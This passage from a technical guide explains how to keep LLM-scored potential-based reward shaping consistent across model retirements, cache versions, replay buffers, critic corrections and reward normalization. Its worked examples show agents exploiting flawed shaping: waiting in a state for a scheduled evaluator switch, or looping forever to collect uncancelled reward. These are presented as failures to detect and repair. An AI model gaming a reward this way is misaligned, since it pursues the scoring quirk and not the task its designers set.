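Snapshots don't change, but providers eventually retire them. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but may give only about two weeks for preview models. The GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025 shuts down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. Some notices are shorter than the six-month rule suggests. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models and tells customers on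 cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them.

Most training runs end well within these periods. Retirement is more of a problem for a developer who resumes a run months later, or for a researcher who wants to add new states to someone else's published table. An open-weight model avoids the problem if the developer keeps a copy of the weights.

Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic and Google both return a "404" error, which is safer than an answer from a different model. But if the program handles this error like an unreadable answer and stores the fallback score recommended earlier for failed parses, every state the agent discovers after the retirement date will get that same score. The program should stop instead. For OpenAI models, it can also check for a retirement date in advance, using the optional `shutdown_date` field in the model list.

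An evaluator's prompt is also better kept in the application's own code, where the program can record the exact text behind each score. OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced that reusable prompts, which developers stored on OpenAI's platform, would shut down on November 30, 2026, and advised moving their text into application code.

### Cache keys with a version

A potential version is the complete set of scores from one fixed evaluator. The program can give each version an identifier and put it in front of every cache key:

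```
version = sha256(model_snapshot, prompt_and_template,
                 sampling_settings, draws_per_state, parser_version)
key = version + ":" + state_key
```

These keys also let the developer return to an old version. Even an extra space in the prompt creates a new version, which is reasonable given how much formatting can affect a model's answers.

The program should fix the version at the start of each episode and use it until the episode ends. If it instead recalculates the identifier at every lookup, an edit to the prompt file can take effect between an agent's arrival in a state and its departure.

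### Keeping or replacing the old scores

| | Extra calls | Scores in use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old evaluator | None | One version | Works only while the old model is available |
| Keep the old scores, use the new evaluator for new states | None | Two scales, permanently | False steps at the edge of the explored area |
| Rescore everything, then switch | One per stored state for each draw | One version at a time | The whole cost comes before the switch |
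| Rescore states as they recur | One per recurring state for each draw | Two scales until all states have recurred | Scores change at scattered times |

Mixing old and new scores can do more harm than keeping the old ones. Suppose three neighboring squares on the way to the goal have old scores of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and a new model would score each 0.20 lower. At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for moving from the first square to the second is about 0.045 under either model. If the program has rescored only the middle square, the reward for that move becomes 0.99 × 0.35 − 0.50, or about −0.15, and the reward for the next move is about 0.24. The mixed table penalizes the first move and rewards the second too much, even though both models rank the squares in the same order.

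A reward can mix the old and new scoring scales when the program uses an old score immediately and queues the state for rescoring. A program that waits for the new score at every lookup keeps its new moves on one scale. But its table still contains old scores for states that haven't recurred, so rewards it recomputes from the table can mix the two scales.

Using the new evaluator only for new states keeps the potential fixed, so the 1999 theorem still applies. But the two models score on different scales. With the stricter model above, every move from a known state to a new one loses about 0.20, which discourages exploration. A more generous model would encourage it. The developer can reduce the gap by having the new model score a few hundred old states, fitting a line between the two sets of scores, and using it to convert all new scores to the old scale. This conversion must stay fixed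 once it is in use.

Rescoring every state is usually the cleanest choice when the old evaluator must be replaced. For the earlier example of 5,000 states, this takes less than a day even with several draws per state, and training can continue on the old table in the meantime. For ten million states, rescoring with one call at a time would take 116 days, so keeping the old scores makes more sense.

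### The theorem for changing potentials

Devlin and Kudenko write the potential as Φ(s, t), the score of state s at time t. Their shaping term is

γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time when the agent arrived in s, and t' is the time when it arrives in s'. The score subtracted on departure is therefore the one from the agent's arrival, even if the program has changed the table since. This is the pairing condition.

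The proof follows the earlier one: the intermediate scores cancel and only −Φ(s_0, t_0) remains, under the same conditions for endless tasks and final states. Averaging over everything that could happen after an action a gives

Q_Φ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, t).

The actions therefore keep the same order, as they do with a fixed potential, and an agent that chooses by comparing values needs only that order.

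Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with potentials that never stopped changing. Q-learning agents had to find a 41-step route through a maze, with a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 at the goal. Each time a shaped agent entered a state, the program gave it a new random potential between 0 and 50, then subtracted the same number when the agent left. This is per-visit reuse with random numbers in place of an evaluator's scores. In another version, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the goal, which encouraged agents to move away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, agents learned the 41-step route under both potentials, but more slowly than agents without shaping.

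Bahrpeyma cautions that the description of the shaped task depends on what causes the changes. If the changes depend only on the date, as when a provider retires a model, the state and the time together describe the task. If they depend on what the learner has done, as when the program rescores a state after ten visits, the description must also include that history. Bahrpeyma warns against treating a guarantee for this larger process as a guarantee for the original task. Whatever causes a change, the cancellation within an episode still holds as long as the program pairs the scores. But the same state can have different shaped values at different times, and a learner that sees only the state can't tell them apart.

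### Switching during an episode

Suppose an agent moves from A to B to C and then ends the episode, with γ = 0.9. The old version scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. While the agent is in B, the program switches to a new version that scores B at 0.3 and C at 0.5.

| Move | Arrival score reused for B | B looked up again |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B→C, discounted by 0.9 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.6) = −0.135 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3) = +0.135 |
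| C→end, discounted by 0.81 | 0.81 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.405 | −0.405 |
| Sum | −0.40 | −0.13 |

If B's arrival score is reused, the sum is −Φ(A), as it should be. Looking B up again leaves a residual of 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.3) = +0.27. A program that looks up both states on every move makes this error, but the training loop given earlier avoids it.

Switching between episodes avoids the problem in either program. The potential at the end of an episode is zero, so no arrival score is left for a later departure score to cancel. The next episode uses only scores from the new version, and its shaping rewards add up to −Φ_new(s_0). Parallel workers finish their episodes at different times, so the program has to keep both tables until every worker has finished its episode under the old version. In a task that never ends, the program can switch at any time but must reuse the last arrival score from the old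 version as the next departure score.

A program that detects a residual before the episode ends can still remove it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader class of methods in which a program may subtract each shaping reward at any later step, or in parts over several steps, provided it subtracts the full amount exactly once. In the example, the agent received 0.3 too much on the second move. If the episode had lasted two more moves, the program could have subtracted 0.3/0.9² = 0.37 on the fourth.

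These methods can slow learning even though they preserve the optimal policies. Forbes and colleagues tested several of them on Montezuma's Revenge, and none did better than an agent that kept its exploration bonus.

### When a residual is harmless

A single residual like the one above rarely matters. It affects one episode and can't be larger than the range of the potential, and the agent can't make it happen again. A learner that trains on stored data may use the faulty transition many times (about 512 with Müller and Kudenko's settings, assuming one update per step), but it is still only one transition among 200,000.

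Refining a stored average also has a limited effect. If the first draw overestimates a state's score by 0.3, later draws pull the average down, and some of that decrease may occur while the agent is in the state. The resulting residuals add up to at most about 0.3 before discounting, however often the agent returns, because the error disappears only once.

Switches that recur on a schedule are more serious. Suppose a program saves money by using a cheap evaluator for the first ten moves of every episode and a better one afterwards, and looks up both states' scores on each move. The cheap evaluator scores B at 0.6 and the better one scores it at 0.3. At γ = 0.99, an agent in B at the switch gains 0.99¹⁰ × 0.3, or about 0.27. Waiting there for up to ten moves reduces a goal reward of 1 by less than 0.10. An agent that can observe the move number will therefore learn to wait in B for the switch,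 and it can repeat this in every episode.

### Transitions in a replay buffer

Many learners keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. After a version change, the buffer contains rewards based on scores that the program no longer uses. Bahrpeyma separates three properties that a developer might want here:

- invariance, meaning that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged;
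- faithful records, meaning that the program can recover the reward the agent actually received;
- a stationary target, meaning that the values the learner is trying to estimate don't move because of the potential.

The example continues with γ = 0.9. The old version scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, and the new version scores them at 0.2 and 0.3. The buffer contains the moves from A to B and from B to A.

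| Scores used for the stored moves | A→B | B→A | One loop, discounted | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 0.14 | −0.24 | −0.076 | −0.40 |
| Both new | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.038 | −0.20 |
| New on arrival, old on departure | −0.13 | −0.42 | −0.508 | −2.67 |
| Old on arrival, new on departure | 0.34 | 0.06 | +0.394 | +2.07 |

The first two rows are consistent, and looping forever earns exactly −Φ(A) in each. Refreshing only one of the two scores leaves a residual at every state. With new departure scores, looping forever earns more than twice a goal reward of 1. With new arrival scores, every additional move lowers the agent's return, which gives it an incentive to end the episode early. The two effects would be reversed if the new version had higher scores than the old one. This mistake can happen when a program saves one score with the transition and looks up the other during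 training.

Storing both original scores with each transition preserves the pairing along the original trajectory and keeps an accurate record of the scores used. But a learner samples single transitions rather than whole trajectories, and those transitions were scored under different versions of the model or prompt, so its target isn't stationary.

The mixture can also distort the comparison between actions. Suppose two equally good actions lead from B to C. B scores 0.6 under the old version and 0.3 under the new one, while C scores 0.5 under both. The shaping reward for either action is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.15 before the switch and 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.15 after it. If the agent took one action mostly before the switch and the other mostly after, the second looks up to 0.3 better until the old transitions leave the buffer or the agent has tried both actions equally often under each version.

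**Recomputing both scores** puts the entire buffer on one version. At that point the learner faces an ordinary task with a fixed potential, which the 1999 theorem covers. Bahrpeyma points out that the program loses the original rewards and that the target moves again at the next recomputation. Keeping the original scores in separate fields avoids the loss and takes only 3.2 megabytes for 200,000 transitions. The target moves again only if the version changes again.

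To recompute a stored transition's shaped reward, the program needs the environment's reward, stored separately from the shaping term, and the cache keys of both states. If it has already rescored the whole table, this requires no more model calls. Otherwise, if states rarely recur, 200,000 transitions could require about 200,000 new scores, which would take 2.3 days at one second each.

**Clearing the buffer.** Bahrpeyma suggests changing versions only at set boundaries and discarding the old transitions there, so that all three properties hold approximately between boundaries. This requires the potential to stay fixed during every update between boundaries, and the learner's other stored quantities to change over when the version does. Clearing the buffer discards experience, which in a task with sparse rewards may include the only successes the agent has had.

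| | Invariance | Faithful records | Stationary target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store both original scores | Along the original trajectory | Yes | No, while versions are mixed |
| Recompute both | Yes, for each version | Only if the originals are kept too | Once versions stop changing |
| Clear the buffer | Yes, if the switch falls between episodes | For the remaining data | Until the next version |
| Refresh only one score | No | No | No |

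Another compromise is to change the scoring model or prompt more slowly. If each version differs only slightly from the last, mixing their scores causes small errors, but doesn't eliminate them. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these choices, so the recommendation to recompute both scores after a single switch rests on the argument above, not on a measured advantage.

When a learner adds up rewards over several moves before an update, all the moves should use scores from the same version of the scoring model and prompt, or the original paired scores. Learners that discard their data after each round of training have no buffer to correct, but their value estimates still have to adjust to the new potential.

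### The disagreement over VLM-PBRS

VLM-PBRS, Müller and Kudenko's system for fitting a potential to image comparisons, trains about 250 versions of its network in a run of a million steps. The system recomputes the stored shaping rewards after each retraining, because the buffer of 200,000 transitions would otherwise mix rewards from about 50 versions of the network. Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem to argue that they can keep improving the potential without biasing the agent toward worse policies.

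Bahrpeyma argues that the citation does not settle this, because the paper doesn't make clear how the program recomputes the rewards. If the program refreshes the arrival score but keeps the old departure score, the terms no longer cancel. If it refreshes both, each recomputation creates a new task with a fixed potential. The learner then faces a series of tasks, whereas the 2012 theorem describes a single process in which each score keeps the value it had when the agent arrived. Bahrpeyma therefore lists the guarantee as reported but unverified.

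The paper's description favors the second reading, because the pseudocode recomputes the shaping rewards with the updated network and the formula for those rewards uses one potential function for both states. If that reading is correct, Müller and Kudenko's conclusion about optimal policies is probably right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem they use. It follows instead from the fact that each of the 250 tasks has the same optimal policies as the original task, so retraining cannot make a worse policy optimal.

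Neither theorem establishes whether the learner converges while the tasks keep changing. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that frequent changes to the shaped rewards may hinder convergence. Their agents still learned faster than with the sparse reward alone, which suggests that the changes were tolerable on the tasks they tested.

Their settings suggest that the target network could cause trouble. This network is a copy of the critic, the part of the learner that estimates future returns, and it follows the critic slowly. Like many learners, theirs uses the copy to estimate the value of the next state. If the critic makes one update per step, about 14% of the target network's weighting in the kitchen tasks still comes from before the last retraining when the next one begins. In the table tasks, where the copy follows faster, almost none does. Freezing the potential for the last part of training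 would remove the problem and give the learner a single fixed task to finish on.

### Correcting the critic

Recomputing the rewards does not update what the critic has already learned. Let V(s) be the value of state s without shaping. By Devlin and Kudenko's result, the critic learns V(s) − Φ_old(s) under the old version and should learn V(s) − Φ_new(s) under the new one. Subtracting one from the other gives

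V_new(s) = V_old(s) + Φ_old(s) − Φ_new(s).

The same correction applies to the Q-value of every action in s. Suppose an agent in B will get a reward of 1 on its third move, so V(B) = 0.81 at γ = 0.9. Under the old score of 0.6, a correct critic outputs 0.21 for B. When the score changes to 0.3, the correct value becomes 0.21 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.51. If the critic had output 0.25 instead, the correction would give 0.55, so the error would stay at 0.04.

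Without the correction, every Q-value in B is 0.3 too low, and the learner has to raise them one action at a time. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the first action the agent tries rises by about 0.03 if the values of the following states are already right. That action then looks better than the others only because the agent tried it. Because a change in the potential affects only the value of the action the agent takes, no set of starting values can reproduce a changing potential, as Devlin and Kudenko proved.

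If the program corrects every state and recomputes every reward, the new scores have no effect on a learner with a Q-table. For a move from s to s', the target and the current value both rise by Φ_old(s) − Φ_new(s), so the difference between them stays the same and the learner makes exactly the updates it would have made under the old version. This follows from Wiewiora's result that a potential acts as a set of starting values, because the correction preserves the old starting values.

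That is ideal if the developer had to change the evaluator because the provider was retiring the old model. But if the developer changed it to get better guidance, the program should correct the Q-values only in states that the agent already knows well. In a state with no updates yet, the Q-values should stay at zero so that the new score acts as their starting value.

A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so the program can only approximate the correction. It keeps a frozen copy of the old critic, samples states from the buffer, and trains the critic to output the old value plus Φ_old(s) − Φ_new(s). This requires both the old and new scores for every sampled state. The program must also correct the target network, or the critic will learn from uncorrected values. States unlike those in the buffer may get the wrong correction. If the learner rescales its rewards, it must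 rescale the correction by the same factor.

When the two versions differ mostly by a constant, it is simpler to adjust the constant term in the critic's output layer. If the new scores are 0.2 lower everywhere, adding 0.2 to that term fully corrects the critic. A separate network that chooses actions needs no correction, because the values of all actions in a state shift equally.

### A migration procedure

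1. Compare the old model's retirement date with the expected end of the run. If the run will end first, keep the old version.
2. While the old model is still available, finish any incomplete averages and save the old table, including the text of each state.
3. Choose the new snapshot, prompt, settings and number of draws, and give them a new version identifier. Fix the range and offset of the scores as well.
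4. Score every stored state with the new evaluator in the background. Training continues on the old table, and states that the agent discovers in the meantime go into both.
5. When the new table is complete, let each worker finish its current episode under the old version. Don't start new episodes yet. In a task that never ends, pause the workers and save their arrival scores.
6. Pause the learner. Recompute both scores of every stored transition from the new table, add the new shaping term to the environment's original reward, and keep the old scores in separate fields. If recomputation is too expensive, clear the buffer.
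7. Correct the critic and its target network, leaving out states where the new scores should guide the agent afresh.
8. Save the new table, the buffer and the corrected networks together, so that a crash can't restore a mixture of versions.
9. Restart the workers and the learner under the new version, and record its identifier with every new transition.

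## Checking that the terms cancel

Mistakes in a cache, a migration or a reward wrapper rarely cause an error message. Instead, the agent learns slowly or learns the wrong thing. Cancellation is simple arithmetic, so a short script can check it from the training log.

### The log and the three checks

For every move, the program should record:

- the worker, the episode and the step number;
- the cache key and potential version behind each of the two scores;
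- the departure score of the state the agent leaves and the arrival score of the state it enters;
- the shaping term;
- whether the episode ended, and why.

The script should compute the shaping term by subtracting the environment's reward from the reward the learner receives. Recomputing the term from the table would test only the table and miss any later changes to the reward.

```
for episode in log:
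    total = 0
    for t, row in enumerate(episode):
        check(close(row.term, gamma * row.arrival - row.departure))
        if t > 0:
            check(row.departure == episode[t-1].arrival)
        total += gamma**t * row.term
    T = len(episode)
    expected = gamma**T * episode[-1].arrival - table[episode[0].key]
    check(close(total, expected))
```

The first check tests the arithmetic of each term, the second tests whether each arrival score equals the next departure score, and the last tests the whole episode. Here `gamma` is the learner's discount factor, and `episode[0].key` is the start state's cache key. The script reads the start state's score from the table because the logged departure score could be wrong, for example if the program carried a score over from the previous episode.

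`close` needs a tolerance. With 64-bit numbers and potentials between 0 and 1, rounding errors over 1,000 moves stay below about 10⁻¹², so a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is generous. Many learners store rewards as 32-bit numbers, which can introduce an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in each term. At γ = 0.99 these errors add up to at most 6 × 10⁻⁶, so 10⁻⁵ is a reasonable tolerance.

The second check can test for exact equality, because both numbers should be copies of one stored score. It also finds faults that checking the episode's sum can miss. A mismatch of 0.01 at step 700 changes the discounted sum by only 9 × 10⁻⁶, and two mismatches with opposite signs can offset each other.

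### A five-step log with one fault

One score in this log is wrong. The episode ends on the fifth move, γ = 0.9, and every score has the same potential version.

| Step | Move | Departure score | Arrival score | Shaping term | Discounted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A→B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.1400 |
| 1 | B→C | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.1350 |
| 2 | C→D | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.2673 |
| 3 | D→E | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.0146 |
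| 4 | E→end | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.5249 |

The discounted terms add up to −0.238 when they should add up to −Φ(A) = −0.40, so the episode has 0.162 too much reward. Each shaping term agrees with the two scores in its row, which rules out an arithmetic error.

Comparing each arrival score with the departure score in the next row locates the fault. The two scores match for B, D and E, but C scores 0.50 when the agent enters it and 0.30 when the agent leaves. The difference, discounted over two steps, is 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.162, which is the whole error.

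The cache keys and versions then narrow down the cause. Both lookups of C used the same key and version, so the stored entry must have changed during the visit, through a race between workers or an eviction. If the keys had differed, the fault would be in `make_key` or in the timing of a subgoal switch, as in the published algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues.

### Repeated visits

The next test pools the logs of all episodes and workers, leaves out final states, and groups the scores by potential version and cache key. Every group should contain exactly one distinct score.

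Per-visit reuse passes the episode test because each visit uses a single number, but it fails this test. In the earlier example, A scored 0.4 and then 0.5, so the group for A contains two scores. Separate caches for each worker also fail, even though each worker's log passes on its own.

A nearly deterministic evaluator can hide a broken cache, because a second call usually returns the same number. Before the real run, the developer can replace the evaluator with a random number generator. The theorem holds for any scores, so the checks should still pass with a working cache, and any unwanted second call will almost certainly produce a mismatch. This test needs no model calls, so the developer can easily run many workers, restart the program halfway, and change an entry on purpose to confirm that the script reports it.

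### Loops

If the agent leaves a state and returns to it L moves later, the shaping terms, discounted from the start of the loop, should add up to

(γ^L − 1)Φ(s).

For the earlier loop from A to B and back, this is (0.81 − 1) × 0.4 = −0.076. The test works on unfinished episodes and tasks that never end, and if a short loop fails, there are only a few moves to inspect.

The correct sum is usually not zero, and it can be positive. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses potentials that rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. At γ = 0.99, a six-action loop from the start back to itself yields about 0.06. As with the earlier loop, this one also delays the remaining shaping reward, which cancels the gain.

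### Endings and time limits

The log must distinguish a real ending from a time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, has separate signals for the two. It uses "termination" for an ending that depends on the state and "truncation" for one caused by a time limit.

Setting the potential to zero at a time limit suits a learner that treats the limit as the end of the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that when the limit exists only to restart training from varied positions, the learner should instead bootstrap, which means adding the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. With this method, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep a simulated one-legged robot hopping for at least a million steps.

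If a learner bootstraps at the limit, the program should use the ordinary potential for the last state. The critic estimates V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), so its estimate already subtracts the potential that the last move added. If the program uses zero instead, a last state with a score of 0.6 makes the learner's target too low by 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. For such a learner, the `final` flag in the lookup procedure should be true only at real endings.

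| How the episode stops | Last arrival score | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0 | −Φ(s_0) |
| Time limit, learner treats it as the end | 0 | −Φ(s_0) |
| Time limit, learner bootstraps | Φ(s_T) | γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) |

The opposite mistake is to use the ordinary potential with a learner that does not bootstrap, which leaves the term γ^T Φ(s_T) uncancelled. With Khabibullaev and Dandekar's limit of 324 steps, this term stays below 4% of the largest potential, but with a limit of 50 steps it could reach 61%.

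The script should also confirm that the last logged state belongs to the episode. Some environment wrappers restart automatically and return the next episode's first state instead of the last one, so a learner that bootstraps would get the wrong score.

### Faults that these tests miss

The tests so far compare stored scores with each other, not with the task, so a table that gives every state a score of 0.5 passes them all. A table that merges "door locked" with "door unlocked" also passes, because the two situations share one cache key and so have the same score.

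To check for cache keys that merge states that should be scored differently, the program can keep several raw descriptions for each key and have the evaluator score them separately, outside training. Keys whose descriptions get scores that differ by much more than the usual noise are worth inspecting. The most direct test of score quality is to compare the shaped run with an unshaped one.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar show how much the quality of the potential matters when the shaping formula is exact. Their agents had to find the one opening in a line of lava. With the shortest-path distance as the potential, the success rate averaged 0.84 over training, compared with 0.56 without shaping. With the straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, it averaged 0.45, which was not statistically significantly different from the rate without shaping.

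The straight-line potential also raised the share of early training episodes that ended in lava from 23% to 53%. Both potentials were negative, so stepping into any terminal state, where the potential is zero, earned a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, ending in lava earned no more shaping reward than reaching the goal, but an untrained agent reacts to the rewards for single steps.

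An agent running in circles therefore doesn't prove that there is a residual. On an easier grid without lava, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential and a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 unshaped agents learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the small positive reward for standing still. They shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

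### Checking the evaluator for drift

The log can't show that the evaluator has changed, because the table keeps returning the old scores for old states while new states get scores from the changed model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 hosted model endpoints every hour for more than four months. For six of the providers, they estimated between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year.

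A developer can detect such changes by rescoring a fixed sample of states at regular intervals. At the start, the program picks the states at random from the table and requests several fresh scores for each. These baseline scores also give an estimate of the evaluator's noise. At each later check, the program requests one new score per state and compares it with that state's baseline average. The requests must bypass the cache, or they will return the stored scores. The program writes the results to a separate file and never to the table.

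The required number of states is

m = σ²(1 + 1/b)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²,

where σ is the noise of one draw, b is the number of baseline draws per state, and δ is the smallest average shift worth detecting. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and set the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Suppose σ = 0.1, as in the earlier examples, with 16 baseline draws and a shift of 0.05. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would give about five false alarms in 100 days, so 0.1% is a better choice, which makes z₁ = 3.29. A 90% chance of detecting the shift makes z₂ = 1.28. Then

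m = 0.01 × 1.0625 × 4.57² / 0.0025 ≈ 89 states.

The baseline takes 1,424 calls, or about 24 minutes at one second each, and every later check takes a minute and a half. The program raises an alarm if the average difference exceeds 0.036 in either direction. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many states.

The value of σ is an assumption until the developer measures it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt 20 or 30 times to measure this kind of variation. The developer can estimate σ to within about 2% by pooling 16 draws from each of 89 states, if the noise is similar in every state.

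Changes in opposite directions can offset each other in an average. If a new model scores half the states 0.2 higher and the other half 0.2 lower, the average difference is still zero. But the average squared difference rises from about 0.011 to 0.051, so the program should track both.

Some providers return token probabilities, which allow a much cheaper check. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a single letter as the prompt and compared the average log probabilities of the first output token. Their method detected changes as small as one step of further training, and hourly checks would cost an estimated $0.14 a year. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

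Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes in a model using only the text of its answers. They look for prompts on which two answers are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can change which one it gives. They find these prompts by sending each candidate three times at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

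States that the evaluator could score either of two ways would be similarly sensitive, but they are unusually noisy, so they should not replace the random sample. A very sensitive test can also react to a hardware change that barely affects the scores. The random sample shows whether the shift is large enough to matter. If it is, the program should stop adding new scores to the table until the developer chooses whether to keep the old version or migrate.

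### How later processing can undo a correct cache

Many programs clip each reward to the range from −1 to 1 to keep the learner's updates similar in size across tasks. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt et al., 2019) points out that this changes the agent's objective. If every nonzero reward is above 1, the agent maximizes how often it gets a reward, regardless of the amount.

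Clipping affects shaping when the potential can fall by more than 1 in a single move. Suppose the potential gives one point for each completed stage of a task, and the agent can complete three stages and then undo them all at once. At γ = 0.99, the four shaping terms are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and −3, and their discounted sum is zero. Clipping turns the −3 into −1, which raises the discounted sum to 1.94 for one loop and about 49 if the agent repeats the loop forever.

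Removing all negative shaping terms is worse still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with the straight-line distance, and none of 20 agents learned either task. Moving back and forth forever between two neighboring squares earned about 2.0, while reaching the goal earned at most 1.

The program can safely clip the evaluator's score before storing it, as `parse_and_bound` does. It can also clip the environment's reward before adding the shaping term, although this changes the task.

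**Normalization with running statistics.** Dividing all rewards by one fixed positive number is harmless, because the task reward and the shaping terms shrink together. But many programs divide by a running estimate of the spread, which changes as training proceeds. If the program divides by c_{t−1} on the move into state s_t and by c_t on the move out, the leftover is

γ^t Φ(s_t)(1/c_{t−1} − 1/c_t).

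If the divisor changes from 0.50 to 0.40, a score of 0.6 leaves a remainder of 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 before discounting. Changes this large are likely only early in training, since a running estimate settles as data accumulate. Subtracting a running average reward is riskier because it adds or removes a little reward on every move, which favors longer or shorter episodes.

Hessel and colleagues describe an alternative called PopArt, which leaves the rewards unchanged and normalizes the critic's targets. Whenever the normalization statistics change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the critic's unnormalized estimates stay the same.

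**Normalization within a group.** GRPO, a common method for training language models, has the model attempt the same task several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that this division generally changes the direction of learning, because the divisor depends on the sampled attempts.

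Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how this can amplify a small shaping reward. Write λs_i for the shaping reward of attempt i, where λ is a small weight. If every attempt fails, the task reward is the same for all of them, and the normalized reward is

(λs_i − λs̄) / (λσ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s,

where s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the s_i. The weight λ has disappeared, so making the shaping reward smaller does not weaken its effect. In Wang's experiments on text-based household tasks, agents trained with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all ended with success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to that of agents without the extra reward.

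Wang's reward scored the model's own predictions of what it would observe next, so the 1999 theorem did not apply to it in any case. If the program normalized whole-episode returns, a cached potential would provide no guidance. All attempts start in the same state and receive the same shaping total, −Φ(s_0), so subtracting the average removes it. Wang's program instead normalized the rewards of single steps, which vary even when the terms cancel in the sum.

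Bahrpeyma calls reward normalization an implementation choice rather than a condition for invariance. That is correct for a fixed divisor, but not for one that depends on the batch. *TACO* (2026), which uses a difference of potentials to train models to use tools, is more careful. It presents the theorem as an argument for its design and claims no guarantee for the full system, because it applies GRPO's normalization.

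**Mixed versions in multi-step returns.** Some learners add up the rewards over a window of several moves and then bootstrap from the critic. The script can apply the sum check to each window and confirm that all its scores have the same version, but it must also compare that version with the critic's. Suppose the window's last state scored 0.6 under the old version and scores 0.3 under the new one. Before discounting, the window adds 0.6, but a critic trained on the new version subtracts only 0.3. With a one-move window and γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 too high, even though every score in the log is correctly paired.

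### Symptoms, causes and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival and next departure scores differ, with the same cache key and version | An entry changed during the visit | Insert only if absent, stop evicting entries, and reuse the arrival score |
| They differ, and so do the cache keys | The cache key includes the time, the last action or a new caption, or the subgoal changed too late | Compute the cache key once per visit, after choosing the subgoal |
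| They differ, and so do the versions | The program switched versions during an episode | Switch between episodes |
| All pairs match, but the error in the sum grows with episode length | Shaping and the learner use different discount factors | Use one shared setting |
| The sum is off by γ^T Φ(s_T) | The potential is not zero at a real ending | Check the `final` flag before the table |
| The critic's targets are wrong only at time limits | The potential at the limit doesn't match the learner's treatment of it | Use zero if the learner stops there, and the ordinary score if it bootstraps |
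| One cache key has several scores across episodes or workers | Per-visit reuse, separate caches or entries lost in a restart | Share one table and save it to disk |
| The logged scores cancel, but the learner's rewards don't | Clipping or normalization after shaping | Clip scores before storing them, and normalize the critic's targets |
| Fresh scores for the fixed sample have shifted | The evaluator changed | Stop adding scores, then keep the old version or migrate |
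| Every test passes, but the agent learns more slowly than without shaping | Poor scores, bad merging or an unsuitable offset | Inspect merged descriptions, average more draws or adjust the offset, then start a new run |
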